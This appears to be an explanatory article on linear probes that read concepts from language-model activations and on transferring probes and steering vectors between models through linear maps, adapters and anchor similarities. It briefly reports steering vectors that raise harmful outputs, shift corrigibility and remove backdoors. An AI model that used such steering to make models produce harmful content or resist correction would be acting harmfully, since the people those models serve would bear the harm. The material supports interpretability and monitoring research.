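# Shared and per-model probes for reading concepts from language model activations

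## What is a probe, and why does it usually work on only one model?

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept, such as toxicity or a factual error, from a language model's internal activations. To build one, researchers run labelled texts through the model without changing its weights, record some of the numbers it computes, and train the classifier to predict the labels from those numbers. Running a trained probe takes very little compute because the model has already done most of the computation. Probes can also be accurate. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) fitted a very simple probe to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and it detected hallucinations (fabricated content) in the HaluEval benchmark with 92.8% accuracy. GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, reached 65.2% when prompted to judge the same texts.

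However, a probe normally works on only one model. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of two basic limitations of ordinary probes. Monitoring ten concepts in ten models takes a hundred probes, and some concepts also require new labels for each model. Several research groups have therefore tried to make one trained detector work on many models. This takes effort because of what a probe reads.

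### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, for instance, has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

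Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for one layer like this, leaving out some normalisation:

h′ = h(previous layer) + Attention(h(previous layer))

h(this layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any layer, the residual stream is the running total of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers usually take it from the residual stream, because everything one layer passes to a later one goes through it.

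In models of this type, each position receives information only from the text before it, so the activation at the last token can reflect the whole passage. Most probes use that one vector, and some use the average over all tokens. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained last-token probes for four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) at every layer of Llama-3-8B. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) at the embedding layer, where the vector represents only the final token, and well above chance at every later layer.

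### The linear probe

The standard probe is linear. It takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and compares it with a threshold:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights with one entry per coordinate, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The number b sets the threshold. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score z = w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the concept is present. This probability is above 0.5 exactly when w·h + b is above zero.

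Logistic regression is the usual way to find w and b. For each training text with label y (1 or 0), it computes a loss of −[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)], and it adjusts w and b to make the average loss as small as possible. A positive example has a loss of about 0.1 if p = 0.9 and about 4.6 if p = 0.01, so confident mistakes dominate the average. Most implementations add a penalty on large weights, which is needed because there are often fewer labelled texts than coordinates. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) used 100 positive and 100 negative training texts per concept, and its narrowest model has 2,048 coordinates. With so few texts, countless choices of w separate the training set perfectly, and the penalty selects one with small weights.

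The difference of means is an alternative that takes less computation. It subtracts the average activation for the negative texts from the average for the positive texts and uses the resulting vector v in place of w. This involves no optimisation, but it ignores how widely the activations scatter within each class, so a noisy coordinate can get too much weight.

What a probe learns depends heavily on the texts it is trained on. Abdelwahab and colleagues built theirs in pairs with the same sentence structure, so that phrasing alone would not reveal the label. In one pair, one speaker aims to reach a million followers and the other needs the followers to see something. They collected 11,854 such examples for ambition. When they ran the probe word by word over a longer story, its output rose above 0.5 as the text came to imply ambition and fell again once the text moved on.

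The most common metric for a probe is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three toxic texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The toxic text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and ranking every harmless text above every toxic one gives 0. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for calling a text toxic, but accuracy does. At a threshold of 0.5, the same probe classifies only four of the six texts correctly.

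Kim and colleagues trained separate probes for each of four models, and the probes averaged 0.963 over nine concepts. They scored 0.999 or better on toxicity in every model, and 0.806 to 0.884 on telling anger from joy. The toxicity scores may be inflated, because the toxic texts were online comments and the harmless ones were news items, so a probe could score well by recognising the genre. The anger and joy texts all came from one dataset.

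### What a high score leaves open

A good score means that the information is present in the activation, but not necessarily that the model uses it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the model's last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model gave the wrong one, compared with about 2% for guessing.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied the same gap using a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. They then ranked the features in two ways, by how heavily the probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's own True/False answer is to them. The top 16 features in each ranking had two in common. Removing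 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped about 1%. This is one probe in one setting (the model was instructed to answer falsely), but it is a reason not to read a probe's weights as a description of how the model decides. The gap matters much less to someone who only wants to flag toxic input.

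The other standard worry is that a powerful probe may learn the task itself, using the activations only to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using the language model ELMo. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and used that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

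| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The MLP scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task but had far more capacity to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected to the design of control tasks. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best control model only memorises and the task hardly resembles language. Researchers still check probes against scrambled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports AUROC minus the AUROC of a control probe, with controls that rule out a probe merely recognising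 how far along a chain of reasoning an activation comes from. Abdelwahab and colleagues instead compressed the activations until a probe had fewer than 80 parameters, and accuracy stayed good. Memorisation is a greater concern for a shared detector than for a linear probe, because a shared detector may put a whole neural network between the activation and the verdict.

### What ties the weights to one model

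The most obvious obstacle is a difference in width. A probe for SmolLM2-1.7B has 2,048 weights, and an activation from OLMo-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so w·h is not defined. Equal widths do not solve the problem. Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B both have a width of 3,072, so a probe for one will run on the other without an error message, but the 500th coordinate of one has no particular relation to the 500th of the other.

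A probe usually works on only one model because of how transformers use the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that every layer reads from and writes to the stream through matrices. One can therefore rotate the whole stream, build the rotation into all of those matrices, and get a model with different activations and identical behaviour. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did this to a trained model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), after adjusting its normalisation so that no step depended on individual coordinates. The loss, initially about 3.02 nats, changed less than it does when one retrains with a different random seed.

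The coordinates are not entirely arbitrary in practice. In large trained models, a few take values up to 20 times larger than any other. The three authors tentatively attribute this to Adam, the training algorithm, because it rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. But this is no reason to expect two models to put the same concept in the same place.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of model A's activations carries the concept and the second carries something unrelated. The probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so its score is the first coordinate. Model B's activations are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x).

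| Text | Concept | Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Same probe's score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| 2 | present | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | absent | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| 4 | absent | (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 |

The old probe's AUROC is 1 on A. On B, the four pairs of a positive and a negative text give one win, one loss and two ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The concept is just as readable in B, since the weights (0, 1) separate the texts perfectly, but the old probe measures along the wrong axis. A 180-degree turn would make the probe rank every pair backwards, giving an AUROC of 0.

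Something like this happens in real networks. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes taking activations from one single-language model and inserting them into another that was trained separately, for example from English to German, to test whether they push the second model towards the right concept. Without conversion, the success rate was clearly below the 50% expected by chance. Converting the activations with a single orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), fitted on translated sentences, recovered most of the effect of inserting the second model's own activations.

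If the relation between two models' activations is known, a probe can be converted from one model to the other with simple algebra. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the conversion for the case where the second model's activations are h′ = Ah + t, with A an invertible matrix and t a constant shift. A probe with weights w and offset b keeps its scores if its weights become w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w and its offset becomes b − w′·t. A difference-of-means vector v instead becomes v′ = Av. The two rules agree when A is a pure rotation, but not when it stretches the activations. If A doubles the first coordinate, for example, w = (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), while v = (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). Code stores both as lists of numbers, so it is easy to apply the wrong rule by mistake.

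Differences in activation scale cause a subtler failure. Suppose positive texts score w·h = 3, negative texts score 1, and b = −2 puts the threshold between them. In a model whose activations are ten times larger, the scores are 30 and 10, so the probe classifies every text as positive. AUROC is still 1, so anyone who checks only AUROC will miss the error. If the scale difference varies across coordinates, the ranking gets worse too. Kim and colleagues deal with this by standardising each model's activations first.

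Layers and tokens also differ between models. SmolLM2-1.7B has 24 layers, OLMo-2-7B has 32 and Qwen3-4B has 36, so a probe trained on layer 30 of one model may have no layer 30 to read in another. The most informative depth also varies. A common workaround is to compare layers at the same fraction of the total, such as halfway. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, may cut the same word at different points, making it unclear which activations to compare. Kim and colleagues stop each passage at a point where every source model's tokenizer ends a token. This is rarely hard, since at least 99.83% of the stopping points shared by the other models also fell at the end of a token for the model left out.

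Most of these differences are bookkeeping. The choice of coordinates is the one that requires learning something about how two models relate.

### What sharing relies on

Two hypotheses suggest there may be a relation to learn. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that the projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is enough for probes if it holds for the concept being probed, which can depend on how the concept is defined. In a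 model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that models trained independently on similar tasks come to represent things in similar ways. Researchers still dispute how far this is true, and Yao and colleagues add that the claim is incomplete until it specifies which differences to ignore. Any two models can count as the same if every invertible linear map is allowed and few enough texts are sampled, but models of different widths and training generally cannot if only rotations and shifts are allowed. Sharing a probe requires a map between these extremes that is simple enough to fit from a modest amount of text and still works on new text.

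The baseline for every attempt at a shared probe is the per-model probe, which is trained and used on one model's activations. Training a separate probe for each model is less wasteful when the text alone determines the label, because the labeled data can be reused. Abdelwahab and colleagues, for example, can use their ambition dataset with any model. But hallucination labels depend on what the particular model answered, so each new model needs its own annotated data, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues stress.

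One way to avoid retraining is to run the same passages through two models, fit a map between their activations, and use it to transfer the probe. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) did this from Pythia-70M to the larger Pythia-160M, and the probes worked reasonably well without retraining on most datasets, though not on those about code and language. Another way is to replace each activation with a list of its similarities to the same model's activations for a fixed set of reference texts. The list has the same length in every model, and if similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between activations, rotating all of a model's activations together leaves the list unchanged.

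The remaining design is a shared trunk with adapters. Each model gets an adapter, usually a single matrix, that converts its activations to a common form, and a single detector, the trunk, serves all the models. A new model needs only a new adapter, and the trunk stays frozen. Kim and colleagues fit their adapters without labels, although the one that maps OLMo-2-7B's 4,096 coordinates into their 3,072-dimensional shared space has about 12.6 million entries, some three thousand times as many as a linear probe on the same model.

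## How can a linear map carry a probe from one model to another?

The simplest way to reuse a probe is to leave it unchanged and translate the activations it reads. A linear map converts activations from the new model, which still needs a probe, to the coordinates of the old model, which has a trained one. The old model's probe then reads the converted activations. Fitting the map uses passages run through both models but no labels for the concept.

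### Fitting the map

Let h be the new model's activation for a passage and g the old model's. The aim is to find a matrix A and a shift c that bring Ah + c close to g. (A map with a shift is strictly affine, but most people call it linear anyway.) Least squares picks the A and c with the smallest total squared error over all the passages. Ridge regression also penalises large entries in A:

minimise Σ‖g − (Ah + c)‖² + α‖A‖²

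Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution. Subtract each model's average activation and stack the results into two matrices, H for the new model and G for the old, with one row per passage. Then, with I as the identity matrix:

Aᵀ = (HᵀH + αI)⁻¹HᵀG

c = (average of g) − A(average of h)

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary least squares. If there are fewer passages than coordinates in h, HᵀH has no inverse and infinitely many maps fit the passages equally well, but any α above zero gives a unique solution. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted maps of this kind between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They used 12,800 passages of Wikipedia text and chose α by the error on another 3,200.

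The fit depends on pairing the passages correctly. *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (2026) reports that a ridge map from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, fitted on 50 factual questions, explained 30% of the variance in Qwen's activations. When the Qwen activations were shuffled, the figure was −24%, worse than always predicting the average.

Suppose the new model's activations have two coordinates and the old model's have three. The old probe has w = (1, 1, 0) and b = −1, and there are four matched passages.

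| Passage | h (new model) | g (old model) | Old probe's score on g | Old probe's score on Ah + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1, 5) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1, −5) | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (3, −1, −5) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 5) | −3 | −3 |

The average of h is (0, 0) and the average of g is (1, 0, 0). HᵀH is four times the identity matrix, so the solution with α = 0 is easy to compute by hand. A has the rows (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and c = (1, 0, 0). For passage 1, Ah + c = (3, 1, 0). The map gives the correct first two coordinates and does not capture the third at all, but the probe does not use the third, so its scores are exact.

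### Folding the map into the probe

Nobody has to keep the map once it is fitted. The old probe's score on a converted activation is w·(Ah + c) + b. Both w·(Ah) and (Aᵀw)·h are the sum of wᵢAᵢⱼhⱼ over all i and j, so they are equal, and

w·(Ah + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the new model, with weights Aᵀw and offset w·c + b. In the example, the weights are (1, 2) and the offset is 0, so the score is h₁ + 2h₂. The earlier conversion rule for a known map needed an inverse because that map ran from the old model to the new one. Fitting the map from the new model to the old one avoids the inverse and lets the two models have different widths.

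Substituting the ridge solution shows where the new weights come from:

Aᵀw = (HᵀH + αI)⁻¹Hᵀ(Gw)

The entries of Gw are the old probe's scores on the matched passages (up to a constant), so this is the formula for a ridge regression that predicts those scores from the new model's activations. In other words, the new probe is trained on the old probe's scores. A single probe can be moved by running that regression directly, without computing A. The full matrix is useful when there are many probes to move, or when some of them don't exist yet.

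It also follows that ordinary training could find any probe that a linear map produces. A per-model probe trained on plenty of good labels should do at least as well. The map reduces the need for new labels, but it also transfers the old probe's mistakes. If the old probe detects toxicity partly by recognising online comments, the new one probably will too.

A probe's threshold may need adjusting after transfer. Regression predictions usually vary less than the quantity they predict, so the transferred scores bunch around their average. With α = 4 in the example, every entry of A halves and the scores become 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But for a rare concept the threshold may sit far above the average score, and a probe with compressed scores would then miss many positives. Checking the threshold requires running a few labelled texts through the new model.

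The map and the probe combine into a single linear probe only when both are linear. If the probe is a small neural network, a linear map can still be folded into the network's first layer. A nonlinear map generally can't be folded into the probe, so the new model's activations must go through the map every time.

### Why a rough map can be enough

In the example, the map explains only a sixth of the variance in the old model's activations, but the old probe works as well on the converted activations as on the real ones. The map's error on a passage is e = g − (Ah + c). The old probe's score on the real activation differs from its score on the converted one by w·e, so an error at right angles to w has no effect on the score. The usual measure of fit, the share of variance explained (R²), counts errors in all of the thousands of directions.

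This works only if the map is accurate in the direction the probe uses. If the old probe also gave a weight of 1 to the third coordinate, its scores on the old model would be 8, −6, −4 and 2. The transferred scores would still be 3, −1, 1 and −3, so passages 3 and 4 would fall on the wrong side of zero.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) proves that, within a single model, a linear probe can recover a set of variables exactly even if those variables explain an arbitrarily small share of the activations' variance.

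Real models show the same gap. Sadeghi and Becker tested their maps on truthfulness (true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions) and sentiment (Yelp reviews). The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on held-out Wikipedia text, but only 13% to 47% on the concept texts. Even so, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of probes computed from the new model's own labelled activations. For truthfulness, the map from Gemma to Llama explained 15% of the variance, yet the Llama probe kept 89% of the above-chance AUROC when applied to Gemma activations through that map.

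The new models' own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, so the transferred probes scored roughly 0.87 to 0.94. The percentages of AUROC kept slightly overstate how well the probes transferred, because AUROC changes slowly near 1. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the gap between positive and negative scores relative to their spread, and the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of it.

They also deliberately moved each probe with the wrong rule, the one for a difference of means. Probes moved into Gemma this way were nearly useless, keeping between −10% and 17% of the above-chance AUROC, while those moved into Llama and Qwen kept 62% to 87%. A programmer who made this mistake could easily attribute the loss to an imperfect map. Restricting the map to a rotation (cut down where the models' widths differ) removes the choice of rule, and this map did about as well as ridge in 10 of 12 cases.

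A high R² can also be misleading, because a map can score well by predicting only a few outlier coordinates. A coordinate 20 times larger than the rest, like the outliers described earlier, contributes 400 times as much variance.

A map also cannot supply information that the new model lacks. In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), linear classifiers mostly kept their accuracy when they read another model's embeddings through an affine map. On the exam benchmark MMLU, however, performance held up when the map went from a stronger model to a weaker one but fell substantially in the other direction. A probe from a strong model may therefore do badly on a weak one, even with a carefully fitted map.

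### Stitching two models together

In the Pythia experiment mentioned earlier, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025) tested their maps differently, with model stitching. One model processes a text up to some layer, a map converts the activation, and a second model's remaining layers finish the computation. If the second model still predicts the next token well, the map has preserved the information those layers use.

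They trained two affine maps together, one in each direction between the models, on 180,000 web documents. The training loss penalised each map's errors, plus any difference between an activation and the result of mapping it to the other model and back. They fixed a layer in the smaller model, then searched the larger model for the layer whose activations correlated best with it.

The Pythia maps were far from perfect by this standard. Pythia-160M has a next-token loss of 3.14 and Pythia-70M has 3.60. Starting in the smaller model and finishing in the larger one gave 3.99, which is worse than either model alone. (A similar stitch from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium did better, roughly matching GPT-2 small.)

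The probes did well despite this. Chen and colleagues tested them on eight datasets with yes-or-no labels. In the most direct test, they converted Pythia-160M's activations to Pythia-70M's coordinates and applied an unchanged probe from Pythia-70M. Averaged over the datasets, this probe was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160M.

They also tested probes that read only 1 to 50 features of a sparse autoencoder. They converted Pythia-70M's autoencoder to Pythia-160M with the same algebra that converts a probe, then compared its features with those of an autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M and with random features. Apart from the weak results on code and language already noted, the transferred probes clearly beat random features without retraining. Probes retrained on the same transferred features did almost as well as probes on Pythia-160M's own features. So the transferred features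 kept the information even on the hard datasets, but the old probes' weights and threshold no longer fitted them.

A probe moved from a narrow model to a wider one also can't use all of the wider model's dimensions. Its new weights Aᵀw are a combination of the rows of A, and A has only as many rows as the narrow model has coordinates. Pythia-70M has 512 coordinates and Pythia-160M has 768, so at least 256 dimensions of the larger model's activation space have no effect on any probe transferred through A.

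### Steering vectors as a harder test

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. The vector is often a difference of means, and the forward map carries it from one model to another. Steering works only if the new model's output responds to the mapped vector, so it tests more than whether the concept can be read from the activations.

Chen and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards other languages with vectors from Gemma-2-2B. The transferred German vector produced German in 83% of responses, against 85% for the larger model's own vector. The figures were 31% and 79% for Swedish, and 4% and 87% for Greek. Languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the maps tended to transfer better. A regression can't learn much about a direction that barely varies in its data, which would explain this pattern and may also explain the trouble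 with code and language probes. It may therefore help if the matched text includes passages that contain the concept, even if nobody labels them.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, with eleven concepts and three chat models: Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted each map by least squares. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2 raised the share of harmful outputs from Llama 2 from 0% to 96%, exactly as much as Llama 2's own vector did. For seven of the concepts, they measured the probability that the model gave the answer matching the concept. The transferred vectors moved this probability in the wrong direction in 4 of 42 cases, and the model's own vector also failed in all four.

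The controls show that the map was necessary. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have the same width, so a vector from one can be inserted into the other without conversion. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), Llama 3.1's probability of giving the matching answer was 82% without steering, 91% with Llama 2's converted vector, and 48% with the same vector unconverted.

In the main result, though, Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same texts that defined the steering vector. If there are fewer texts than coordinates and the source model's activations on them are linearly independent, unpenalised least squares reproduces the target model's activations exactly. A difference of means is a weighted sum of activations, so the map must turn the source model's vector into the target model's own. Matching that vector's performance would then be weak evidence that the two models are alike.

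In their second experiment, they avoid this by fitting the map on texts about a different concept. Most vectors still worked, but often less well. The six harmfulness transfers produced harmful outputs 32% to 94% of the time, compared with 88% to 98% before. This is better evidence that one map can work for several concepts, and also shows that the choice of text matters a lot.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, moved steering vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for two safety tasks: refusing harmful requests and removing backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). The transferred vectors changed the models' outputs predictably. They also used autoencoder maps to switch between the behaviour of a base model and that of its fine-tuned version. This is a different task from moving a concept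 between model families, so it doesn't show whether nonlinear maps work better than affine ones for moving concepts.

Sadeghi and Becker transferred both probes and steering vectors between the same models, and the steering vectors lost more. The transferred vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own vectors. In 11 of 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the matching probes kept (9 of 12 on the stricter measure of separation). The 12 cases are not independent because they all come from three models.

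In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. After normalisation, the converted activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the real ones. But adding them to the larger model did not help it answer questions that take several steps of reasoning, and replacing its own activations with them made it perform worse.

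Successful steering is therefore good evidence for a map, but failed steering is only weak evidence against using the same map for probes. A transferred probe only has to separate the positive texts from the negative ones along one direction, and it doesn't change the new model's computation.

### Letting one layer correspond to several

All the maps so far connect one layer to one layer, and someone has to choose the pair. But the information at layer 14 of one model may be spread over several layers of another. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a linear map that predicts each layer of one model from all the layers of the other, with a separate matrix for every pair of layers. Combining a linear probe with this map would give a linear probe on all the new model's layers at once. The paper leaves the map untrained because training it would take too much computation.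 Between Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), the map would need 896 matrices with about 11 billion entries in total, more than the number of parameters in either model.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, found a cheaper version, which they call MATCHA. It first mixes layers and then converts coordinates:

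1. Each layer of the old model has a learned query vector, and one learned matrix turns each of the new model's activations into a key vector.
2. The dot products of a query with all the keys, after a softmax, give positive weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much each of the new model's layers contributes to that old layer.
3. A single matrix, shared by all layers, converts the weighted average to the old model's width, and a small neural network adjusts the result.

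The weights depend on the input, so how closely two layers correspond can vary from prompt to prompt. Sudakov and colleagues trained a map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using about 1,000 prompts. The learned weights mostly followed relative depth, with each old layer drawing on a band of neighbouring layers. Keeping only the strongest layer in each band lowered retrieval accuracy, but the researchers seem to have trimmed the trained maps without retraining them, which would exaggerate the loss.

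The probe test used linear probes trained on the old model to detect hallucinated answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The probe from the best layer was then applied to the new model's converted activations. The table gives the average AUROC, grouped by how many layers the new model has compared with the old one.

| Map | Same number of layers | New model has more | New model has fewer |
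|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| One layer, same relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| One layer, counting back from the last | 0.647 | 0.634 | – |
| Several layers, by optimal transport | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
| Separate linear regression per layer (Command-V) | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |

The second row is the fairest comparison with MATCHA, because that map uses the same coordinate conversion and training procedure. Mixing layers adds about 0.03 to 0.04 when the new model has no more layers than the old one. When it has more, the gain is 0.004, which is within the variation between training runs.

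The second and last rows pair layers in the same way, and the nonlinear map outperforms the linear one by 0.05 to 0.06. However, the two methods also differ in how much data they use. Command-V fits a separate linear map for each layer on about 1,000 prompts, fewer than the number of coordinates in any of these models. The nonlinear map shares one conversion across all layers, so that conversion is fitted on far more data. A shared linear conversion might close much of the gap.

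None of these scores would make a good detector. A map may have less to carry for hallucination than for sentiment or toxicity, because hallucination labels differ from model to model. The folding identity also does not hold for MATCHA, because its weights change with the input and its last step is nonlinear. In practice this adds little delay, since a conversion takes about 0.06 milliseconds.

### Why pairwise maps multiply

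Sudakov and colleagues needed 42 maps for seven models because each model needs a map to each of the other six. In general, n models need n(n − 1) maps, so ten models need 90, and an eleventh adds 20 more. Each map requires matched activations and a separate quality check, and some pairs have no good linear map.

With adapters into a shared space, the number of maps grows more slowly, because n models need only n adapters. Moving activations between models also requires an adapter out of the space for each model. If Eₘ is model m's adapter into the space and Dₖ is model k's adapter out of it, an activation h from model m becomes Dₖ(Eₘ(h)) in model k. Kim and colleagues built their system this way, and their five adapter pairs cover all 20 routes between five models.

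A compromise that takes less compute is to train every probe on one reference model and fit a map from each other model's activations to the reference model's. For n models, this requires only n − 1 maps, each a plain ridge regression, and every linear probe can still be combined with a map into a single linear probe on the other model's activations. Because the reference model's activations are the shared space, any concept that the reference model represents poorly is hard to detect in all the others.

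## Can reference examples replace a learned map between models?

Fitting a linear map takes matched passages, often thousands of them, and every new model needs its own fit. Relative representations need only a few hundred passages and no fitting. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced the idea: describe each activation by how similar it is to the same model's activations for a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. If the K anchors have activations a₁ to a_K, an activation h becomes the list

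r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), …, cos(h, a_K)), where cos(h, a) = h·a / (‖h‖‖a‖)

Each entry in a list corresponds to the same anchor text in every model, so a probe trained on one model's lists can be used on another's. To add a new model, you run the anchor texts through it once and store their activations.

This example uses three anchors and one new text. Model B's activations are model A's, rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in length. Model C's activations are model A's with the first coordinate tripled.

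| | Activation in A | In B | In C | Cosine with the new text in A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text | (4, 3) | (−6, 8) | (12, 3) | – | – | – |
| Anchor 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | (6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Anchor 3 | (3, 4) | (−8, 6) | (9, 4) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A and B give the same list, although their activations look nothing alike. C gives a different list. A probe that flags texts whose second similarity is above 0.5 would flag this text in A and B but miss it in C.

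### What cosine similarity cancels

Suppose the new model's activations are h′ = sQh, where s is a positive number and QᵀQ = I, so that Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The anchors change in the same way, so

h′·a′ = (sQh)ᵀ(sQa) = s²hᵀQᵀQa = s²(h·a)

The map multiplies lengths by s, so ‖h′‖‖a′‖ = s²‖h‖‖a‖. The two factors of s² cancel, so cos(h′, a′) = cos(h, a). The proof uses only QᵀQ = I, so it also applies to a tall matrix Q that maps a narrower model's activations into a wider model's space.

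If a general matrix M replaces sQ, the inner product becomes hᵀMᵀMa. The cosines stay the same for every h and a only if MᵀM is a multiple of the identity, which makes M a scaled rotation. For model C, MᵀM has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so some cosines change. Shifting every activation by a constant vector also changes the cosines, but subtracting each model's average activation removes the shift.

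Real models differ by more than a rotation. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to sort questions by type using anchor similarities from one pretrained text encoder, then tested it on similarities from another. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell from 88% on the first encoder to 76% on the second. The score of a classifier that used raw activations fell from 92% to 21%.

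### Whitening turns a linear distortion into a rotation

Whitening rescales a model's activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of model A's activations over a large set of texts. The whitened activation is z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ). Now suppose another model has h′ = Mh + t, where M is any invertible matrix and t is a shift. Its mean is μ′ = Mμ + t and its covariance is Σ′ = MΣMᵀ, so

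z′ = Σ′^(−1/2)(h′ − μ′) = Σ′^(−1/2)M(h − μ) = Qz, with Q = Σ′^(−1/2)MΣ^(1/2)

QQᵀ = Σ′^(−1/2)(MΣMᵀ)Σ′^(−1/2) = Σ′^(−1/2)Σ′Σ′^(−1/2) = I

After whitening, the two models' activations differ only by the rotation Q, which doesn't change cosine similarities. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes whitening as fixing the metric, the rule for measuring angles, based on how the activations vary. No scale factor remains, so the whitened inner products also match, and a probe can use them to keep information about length. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) uses this inner product as its similarity measure, (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ).

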